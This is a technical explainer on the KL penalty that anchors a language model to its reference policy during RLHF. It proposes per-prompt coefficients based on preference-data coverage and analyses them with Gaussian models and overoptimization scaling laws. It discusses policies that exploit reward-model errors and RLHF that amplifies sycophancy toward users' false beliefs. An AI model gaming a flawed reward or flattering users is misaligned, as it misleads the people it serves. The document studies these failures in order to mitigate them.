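# Data-coverage-weighted anchoring to a reference policy in language model fine-tuning

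## The reference policy, the penalty and the proposed change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of a language model's responses, train a second network to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. The scores are only predictions, so the training objective usually includes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen earlier version, the reference policy. The penalty rate is the same for every prompt. Coverage-weighted anchoring would instead set a high rate where preference data are thin or the predicted scores are doubtful, and a low rate where the evidence is strong.

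### From comparisons to a reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, described an early version of the pipeline, which trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on human choices among four candidate texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with choices between two candidates. Training started from a supervised model, a network that had learned to continue text from a large corpus and then to imitate examples of good summaries. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it $\pi(y\mid x)$.

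The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics that turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, labelers should be equally likely to pick either. They should pick the higher-scored response about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 88% if it is 2. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice, averaged over the data. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the gap, so developers can choose any zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the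 average score of the human-written summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the method to a broad mix of customer prompts. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses per prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, while the training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That average is good, but a developer can't tell from it which prompts the reward model gets wrong, and the case for coverage-weighted anchoring is about those prompts.

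### The objective

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of training prompts, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the frozen supervised model. The KL divergence on a prompt is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is large when $\pi$ often produces responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never does. To estimate it, a training program samples responses from $\pi$, computes their log-probabilities under both policies and subtracts. The coefficient $\beta$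 is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

If $\pi$ puts all its probability on one response to which the reference policy gives probability $p$, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, or 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. With $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.69 in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.69 means odds of two to one. Always giving this one-in-a-million response therefore achieves a higher objective than keeping the reference policy if the reward model predicts that people would choose it over a response of average score more than two times in three, which is fine if the prediction is right.

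Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. It also remains in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO uses the known form of the objective's optimal policy to fit the language model directly to preference pairs, and that both $\beta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ still appear in the formula.

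### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues already gave more than one reason for the penalty, and the reasons come apart once the coefficient varies.

One purpose of the penalty is to limit the exploitation of reward errors. The reward model is trained on labelers' judgments of responses from earlier policies. As training moves $\pi$ away from those policies, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and some of its highest scores there will be mistakes. Training then pushes the policy toward those mistakes. The result is overoptimization, in which the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Collecting more data is another remedy. When Ziegler and colleagues gathered fresh labels on the policy's current responses throughout training, labelers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a policy trained only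 on early labels. On simpler style tasks, the fresh labels made little difference.

When a program can check the answer, the reward has less error for the model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for long reasoning, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. It uses no KL term, though the stated reason is that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists newer recipes without the penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and links the penalty's smaller role to checkable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization. Coverage-weighted anchoring therefore matters mainly when the reward is learned.

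The penalty also has to preserve abilities and fluency that the reward does not measure. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only style, and the KL term was included to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is less effective at preserving wider abilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that RLHF lowered scores on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising $\beta$ cut the reward considerably and never fully restored those scores, whereas mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates reversed the losses while reducing the reward only slightly. Still, Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the original and the trained policy, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting of old tasks. (They measured it in the opposite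 direction, averaging over the original policy's responses.) This finding is a reason for caution about weakening the penalty on well-covered prompts, because moving away from the reference policy on those prompts can damage abilities elsewhere, however good the preference data are.

A policy that only maximises reward also tends to give one response repeatedly, and *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) lists the diversity inherited from the reference policy among the reasons to regularise. However, the penalty doesn't reliably preserve that diversity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) proved that the optimal policy is often concentrated on a single kind of response. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.001$,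 a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better response about $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other. If two correct answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy for any $\beta$, so varying the coefficient by prompt can't change it.

How much diversity the penalty preserves depends on the reference policy and the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with $\beta=0.3$. On the PantryPlan task, the reference policy had a diversity score of 0.91, and the trained model scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the model trained with the same coefficient solved 20.7%, while a method that rehearses stored correct solutions solved 81.6%.

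Only one of the penalty's functions, limiting reward errors, depends on the data behind the reward model. Ten thousand clean comparisons on a question make the reward model's scores there more trustworthy, but they do not protect the language model's reading comprehension or the variety of its answers. Good coverage can therefore justify a looser penalty only to the extent that reward error was the reason for a tight one. A designer could keep a minimum coefficient everywhere to serve the other functions, or use other tools for them, as the InstructGPT team did by also training on pretraining text.

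### A coefficient that depends on evidence

Take two prompts. Thousands of preference pairs concern how long to boil an egg. None concerns whether a grazing licence survives the sale of the farm. The standard objective has the same $\beta$ for both. Coverage-weighted anchoring replaces it with a function of the prompt:

$$J_{\beta(\cdot)}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

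where $\beta(x)$ falls as the evidence about rewards on $x$ grows. With a minimum for the penalty's other jobs, it might be $\beta(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1u(x)$, where $u(x)$ measures uncertainty about the reward. The alternative is a limit on each prompt's divergence: maximise expected reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\delta(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

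with $\delta(x)$ small for the grazing licence and larger for the egg. The choice matters when the reward model is badly wrong. Under a limit, no score, however inflated, can push the policy past $\delta(x)$. Under a coefficient, a large enough error still can.

Developers already vary $\beta$, but not as fully as the proposed change would. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes used a controller that raised $\beta$ when the average divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, but at any moment every prompt had the same coefficient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight Chinese model, comes closer, reporting that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. It describes this as a matter of practice and does not derive the strengths from any measure of coverage.

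A cruder option is to leave out the prompts on which the reward model is poor. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, treats instruction-following and agentic prompts as unsuitable for its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response met complex constraints. Omitting a prompt constrains the policy less than giving it an infinite $\beta(x)$. All prompts share the network's weights, so training on prompts about eggs can still change the answer about grazing licences, and if the grazing prompt is absent, no term in the objective penalises that change.

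The coefficient could also vary by response as well as by prompt. The amount of evidence usually varies among responses to the same prompt: labelers may have compared hundreds of short, plain answers about eggs but never a 3,000-word essay. A coefficient $\beta(x,y)$ on each response's log-ratio would reflect this difference, but it could also move the policy away from the reference when there is no reward to gain. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are equal, and their coefficients are 1 and 3. The weighted penalty is then lowest when the policy gives 71% to the response with coefficient 1 and 29% to the other. This shift towards better-supported responses may be welcome, but it works like a change in the reward, so the penalty no longer only anchors the policy to the reference. Prompt-level coefficients avoid this problem because each prompt's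 divergence is lowest at the reference policy whatever its coefficient.

The penalty coefficient can vary by token because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (the words or word pieces the model produces in turn), and InstructGPT's training applied the penalty token by token. If the coefficient depends only on the text so far, the reference policy still has the lowest penalty. Setting the coefficient for each token is difficult because labelers compare whole responses, so their choices do not directly show for which tokens confidence in the reward model is justified.

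### Data coverage, response coverage and the reference policy's certainty

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature, and people easily confuse both with how sure the reference policy is of its own answer.

Data coverage is how much of the preference data bears on a prompt and response. It is the quantity that the proposal needs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the prompts on which labelers gave preferences from those used in later training, and defines a coverage coefficient

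$$C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the reward model's training distribution, $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\chi^2$ is a divergence that averages the squared relative difference between the two. The coefficient splits into one part for the shift in prompts and another for the shift in responses. It equals 1 when the distributions match and grows as they separate.

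But $C(\theta)$ is one number for a whole policy, and a penalty that varies by prompt needs a figure for each prompt. Suppose legal questions make up one in 10,000 of the labelled prompts and one in 100 of the prompts in later training, with everything else equal. Then $C(\theta)$ is only about 1.4, although legal questions are 100 times more common in later training than in the labelled data.

A count of matching preference pairs would be a local measure of coverage, but too strict, because data on one topic can help with another. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and these policies summarised news articles nearly as well as human writers without any training on news. Preference pairs about tenancies, or just about clear explanation, may likewise help a reward model score answers about the grazing licence. A small gap in scores also doesn't show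 that data are lacking. If labelers split evenly between two answers about eggs, a reward model trained on thousands of their choices should give both answers similar scores.

Response coverage is how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses. It can be high where data coverage is zero. For example, a model trained on many legal texts may give a sound answer about the licence half the time, even though no labeler saw the question. Response coverage can also be low where data are plentiful, if people consistently prefer a kind of answer that the reference policy rarely produces. It determines how much the fine-tuned model must diverge from the reference policy to give good answers, but not whether the reward model can distinguish them from bad ones.

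The reference policy is certain when it concentrates its probability on few responses. It might give 99% to one answer about the licence because the same web page appeared many times in its pretraining text. That repetition is not evidence of what people prefer, but the resulting certainty strongly affects the penalty. If there are only two possible answers, moving 49 percentage points of probability away from the favourite produces a divergence of 1.61. If the reference policy had given that answer 75%, the same shift would produce a divergence of 0.53. The problem also occurs outside language models. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that a reference policy learned from demonstrations can itself cause training to go wrong. A uniform $\beta$ therefore already restricts changes more on some prompts than on others, depending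 on the reference policy's confidence, whether or not any preference data support that confidence.

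## How one coefficient spreads movement across prompts

A uniform coefficient holds the policy more tightly on some prompts than on others, partly because of the reference policy's confidence and partly because of the estimated rewards. The policy moves furthest on prompts where the reward model's scores differ most between responses, whether those differences come from real quality or from the reward model's mistakes.

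### The optimal policy

For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises the objective has a closed form:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it independently, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

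The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in one prompt's share of the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$ and negative for every other policy, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only optimum. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the full objective is an average of these one-prompt problems, so solving each of them solves the full problem. If the coefficient varies by prompt, the same formula therefore holds with $\beta(x)$ in place of $\beta$.

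Only differences in score matter. A score gap of $d$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by $e^{d/\beta}$, which gives the factor of $10^{43}$ in GX-Chen and colleagues' example.

Actual training runs fall short of this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, using a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model trained for safety. Even after an extensive search over settings, all three methods achieved substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close. The formula therefore describes the policy that the objective favours, which a training run may not reach.

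### Movement follows the spread of the scores

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. Under the optimal policy, the average score is higher by $s^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derives this value for the divergence measured in the opposite direction. The two directions agree when scores are normally distributed. With $\beta=1$, a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a divergence of 0.125, while one with a standard deviation of 2 gets a divergence of 2, sixteen times as much.

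For rewards of 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reference policy's success rate. When $\beta$ is large, the divergence is approximately $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$. Bae and colleagues give this expression as a lower bound, but at $p=0.9$ and $\beta=1$ it equals 0.045, while the exact divergence is 0.035. Still, movement is small on prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and larger on those in between.

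Bae and colleagues treat large movement as a sign that a prompt is worth training on. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, keeping only prompts that it currently solved between 30% and 70% of the time. Its average score on five benchmarks was 30.1%, compared with 26.3% without the filter. A program checked the answers, so the spread in rewards came from real differences between right and wrong responses. A learned reward model can produce just as much spread on a grazing-licence question that it can't score reliably, and selecting prompts for large movement would then favour those with the largest reward errors.

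Developers can estimate the movement on each prompt before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use scored samples from the reference policy to compute the optimal policy's reward and its divergence from the reference, usually with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. The estimates need more samples when $\beta$ is small, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the averages.

### A Gaussian model of signal and noise

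A simple model shows how much a separate coefficient for each prompt could gain. The calculation is original, but it uses the Gaussian formula above and an identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove. By that identity, any quantity's average under the optimal policy minus its average under the reference policy equals the quantity's covariance with $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ under the reference policy.

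Let the true reward vary across the reference policy's responses with variance $V$. The reward model's score is the true reward plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$ that has no relation to the true reward, and both are normally distributed. The scores then have variance $V+\sigma^2$, but their covariance with the true reward is only $V$. With coefficient $\beta(x)$, the optimal policy therefore has

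$$\text{true gain}=\frac{V}{\beta(x)},\qquad \text{apparent gain}=\frac{V+\sigma^2}{\beta(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{V+\sigma^2}{2\beta(x)^2}.$$

Noise adds to the divergence without adding to the true gain. To weigh one against the other, let $\beta_0$ be the real cost of a unit of divergence, in lost abilities, fluency or variety. The net value of training on the prompt is

$$\frac{V}{\beta(x)}-\beta_0\,\frac{V+\sigma^2}{2\beta(x)^2}.$$

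Setting the derivative with respect to $1/\beta(x)$ to zero gives the best coefficient:

$$\beta(x)=\beta_0\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\Big).$$

This has the form $\beta_0+\beta_1u(x)$ suggested earlier, with $u(x)=\sigma^2/V$ and $\beta_1=\beta_0$.

Take two prompts, A and B, with $V=1$ at both and $\beta_0=1$. The noise variance is 0.25 at A and 4 at B.

| Coefficients | $\beta$ at A, B | KL at A, B | Net value at A, B | Total |
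|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, set to $\beta_0$ | 1, 1 | 0.625, 2.5 | 0.375, −1.5 | −1.125 |
| Best uniform | 3.125, 3.125 | 0.064, 0.256 | 0.256, 0.064 | 0.32 |
| Separate | 1.25, 5 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |

Under either uniform coefficient, the policy moves four times as far at B, where the scores are mostly noise, as at A. Separate coefficients reverse this ratio. With $\beta=1$, the reward model predicts a gain of 5 at B, but the true gain is 1.

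However, most of the improvement over $\beta=1$ comes from raising the uniform coefficient to 3.125, which increases the total from −1.125 to 0.32. Using separate coefficients adds another 0.18. A fair test of coverage-weighted anchoring must therefore compare it with a well-tuned uniform penalty. The result also depends on how much $\sigma^2/V$ varies across prompts. If it were the same for every prompt, one coefficient would be optimal no matter how noisy the reward model was.

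That ratio differs from data coverage because it also depends on how much the reference policy's answers vary in quality. Suppose thousands of comparisons have reduced the noise on the egg prompt to 0.05, but the reference policy's answers are all about equally good, with $V=0.01$. On the grazing licence prompt, the noise is 2, but the answers range from sound to badly wrong, with $V=4$. The best coefficient is then $6\beta_0$ for the egg prompt and $1.5\beta_0$ for the licence prompt, although the egg prompt has far better data. There is almost nothing to gain on the egg prompt, but the example shows that a count of nearby preference pairs can rank prompts in the wrong order.

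The best coefficient is also proportional to $\beta_0$, so it would be zero for every prompt if divergence itself carried no penalty. This is because unrelated noise never lowers the true reward in this model. It only increases the divergence needed for a given gain. Such noise therefore cannot produce the decline in true quality seen in overoptimization.

When a program checks answers reliably, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and the formula reduces to $\beta_0$. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models on mathematics with such a reward in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, using a sharpened version of the original model as the reference policy. On the Math-500 benchmark, lower values of $\beta$ gave better and more stable performance, as expected if diverging from the reference policy does little harm on that task.

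### Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO's reward normalization, a common training step, already changes the effective coefficient from prompt to prompt. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the KL term is unchanged, dividing a prompt's rewards by $s$ has the same effect on its optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the divergence about $1/(2\beta^2)$ on every prompt the model solves only some of the time.

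Equal movement does well in the two-prompt example. With the best overall setting, the effective coefficients are 1.67 at A and 3.33 at B, and the total net value is 0.45, close to the 0.5 from separate coefficients. But dividing by the total spread does not account for how much of that spread is noise. If the scores at A and B had the same variances as before, 1.25 and 5, but no noise, a uniform coefficient of 1 would be optimal and give a total of 3.125. Dividing by the spread would give at most 2.81, because it would needlessly restrain the policy at B.

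With right-or-wrong rewards, the division weakens the anchoring most on the easiest and hardest prompts. The effective coefficient is $0.5\beta$ at a success rate of 50% and $0.22\beta$ at 5%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect in the training updates, where an improvement on a prompt solved 5% or 95% of the time has more than twice the weight of one on a prompt solved half the time. The adjustment therefore depends on difficulty and doesn't measure how much evidence supports the reward.

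### Shrinking the rewards instead

The same reasoning lets a developer leave $\beta_0$ alone and shrink the scores. Let $m$ be the average score on the prompt under the reference policy, and replace each score by

$$\tilde r(x,y)=m+\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}\,\big(r(x,y)-m\big).$$

With coefficient $\beta_0$, these scores give the same optimal policy as the original scores with coefficient $\beta_0(1+\sigma^2/V)$. At B, every score moves four fifths of the way to the average. In the Gaussian model, $\tilde r$ is also the best estimate of the true reward given the score, so raising the coefficient on an uncertain prompt is equivalent to trusting the reward model's scores less on that prompt.

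Raising the coefficient and shrinking the scores are exactly equivalent only if the network can set its policy on each prompt independently. With shared weights, changing the policy on one prompt also affects others, and the two methods balance the prompts differently. On each prompt, the raised-coefficient objective is the shrunken-score objective multiplied by $(V+\sigma^2)/V$, apart from a constant. This factor is 1.25 at A and 5 at B, so raising the coefficient gives B four times as much weight relative to A as shrinking the scores does. Shrinking the scores matches the net value defined above. Raising the coefficient protects B more when training on other prompts spills over into it, which a developer might prefer if $\sigma^2$ may understate the real error there.

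### Penalties and hard limits

Limiting divergence instead of penalising it gives the same family of policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that maximising reward under a limit is equivalent to using a penalty whose coefficient is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the extra reward that a slightly looser limit would allow. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the divergence averaged over prompts and obtains one multiplier for all of them. Movement therefore remains uneven across prompts under a target for average divergence, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used.

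Separate limits $\delta(x)$ give separate multipliers. In the Gaussian model,

$$\beta(x)=\sqrt{\frac{V+\sigma^2}{2\,\delta(x)}}.$$

Limits of 0.4 at A and 0.1 at B reproduce the coefficients 1.25 and 5, so a developer who knew the variances could use either method.

The methods give different results when the variances are wrong. Suppose the noise variance at B is really 16. With the coefficient fixed at 5, the divergence rises to 0.34 and the net value falls to −0.14. With the limit fixed at 0.1, the multiplier rises to 9.2 and the net value is about 0.01.

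But a limit can also cause movement where there is little to gain. For a prompt with $V=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.04$, the same ratio as at B, a coefficient of 5 allows a divergence of 0.001 and gives a tiny positive net value. Under a limit of 0.1, the optimal policy diverges by the full 0.1 because some responses still score slightly higher than others, and the net value is −0.08. Using a coefficient together with a limit would address both failures, but it would add a second quantity to set.

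### Where the model fails

The Gaussian formulas hold only for moderate movement. With $\beta=0.05$ and a standard deviation of 1, they give a new average score 20 standard deviations above the old one and a divergence of 200. A normal curve fitted to ordinary samples gives almost no information about responses that far out. Heavy-tailed errors, for which measurements exist, are a worse problem because $Z(x)$ can then be infinite, and Dymetman's proof of the optimum requires it to be finite.

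The assumption that errors are unrelated to quality matters more. Adding the same error to the score of every response to a prompt has no effect, but an error that favours one type of response can lower the true reward. Suppose $V=1$, the error variance is 4, and the covariance between error and true reward is −1.5. The scores then have a variance of 2, so the prompt looks less noisy than B. But the true reward falls by $0.5/\beta$ for every value of $\beta$, so the best policy is the reference policy.

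Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is an error of this type. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts that contained a user's false belief and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score than the correcting ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

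A higher coefficient reduces this drift toward agreeing with the user but does not reverse it. If half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user and they score 0.5 higher than the rest, their share rises to 99% at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 52% at $\beta=5$. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing responses, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

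This kind of error is a serious problem for weighting by coverage. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and still find the bias, because it comes from the labelers' choices. More comparisons would reduce the reward model's uncertainty about the biased scores, and a coefficient based on coverage would then loosen the penalty. Comparing several reward models doesn't solve the problem either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging them removes their independent errors but not their shared ones.

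The model also ignores differences in noise between responses to the same prompt, which are the reason for weighting by response.

Even if the model's assumptions held, developers would not know $V$ and $\sigma^2$ separately, because they can estimate only the sum from scored samples. If the sum is 5, the coefficient should be $5\beta_0$ when signal contributes 1 and noise 4, but $1.25\beta_0$ when signal contributes 4 and noise 1. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

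Underestimating the noise variance at B does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true variance is 4 and a developer estimates 16, the coefficient becomes 17 and the total net value of the two prompts falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the developer estimates 1, the coefficient becomes 2 and the total falls to 0.275, below the 0.32 from the best uniform coefficient. A developer can find that uniform coefficient by trying several values and asking people to judge the results, without estimating the noise on any prompt.

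## What has been measured with a uniform penalty

Choosing $\beta$ by trial requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with a gold reward, a stronger reward model that stands in for true quality. Their curves are still the usual starting point for arguments about how strongly to anchor a policy to its reference.

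### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward. They optimised the policy with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

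With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method and proxy, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and found that it still held at $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though the gains followed no simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data made no difference, while four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially.

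Gao and colleagues found that independent normal noise alone can't make the gold reward fall, which matches the Gaussian model of the previous section. They attribute the fall mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data, which a measure of data coverage might detect.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough price for setting the penalty wrongly. If $d^*$ is the distance at the peak, then

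$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)}{R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)}=\frac{d}{d^*}\Big(1-\log\frac{d}{d^*}\Big),$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. A policy that stops at half the best KL divergence keeps 95% of the best gain, and one that goes to twice the best keeps 92%. At four times the best, 61% remains, and at 7.4 times, nothing. Gao and colleagues fitted averages over prompts, so individual prompts may behave differently. But if they do follow curves of this shape, a uniform penalty costs little unless the best divergence varies between prompts by much more than a factor of two.

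### What the penalty added

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in almost all of their reinforcement learning runs, but in one experiment they varied its coefficient, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher coefficient made the run settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at a given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have done as well. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, and this indirect restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

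This is weak support for a uniform penalty, but it isn't strong evidence against a varying one. Early stopping ends training on every prompt at once, whereas a coefficient $\beta(x)$ could let the policy keep moving on the egg question while holding it still on the grazing licence. Two policies with the same average divergence could therefore have very different gold rewards. The experiment varied a single coefficient shared by all prompts, so it couldn't test this.

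Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

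### How the best divergence grows with data

Gao and colleagues left open how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, which matters more for coverage-weighted anchoring than their other variables do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law for it. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within an average divergence $K$ of the reference can gain more than

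$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of $pM$. In their proofs the proxy is the best estimate that the data allow, so exceeding this budget brings no benefit but does no harm. In practice, the harm comes from reward models that extrapolate badly.

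Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. When simulated noise flipped a third of the labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows very slowly than that it grows as the square root of $\log M$. They reweighted and selected samples from the reference policy and did not train a new policy.

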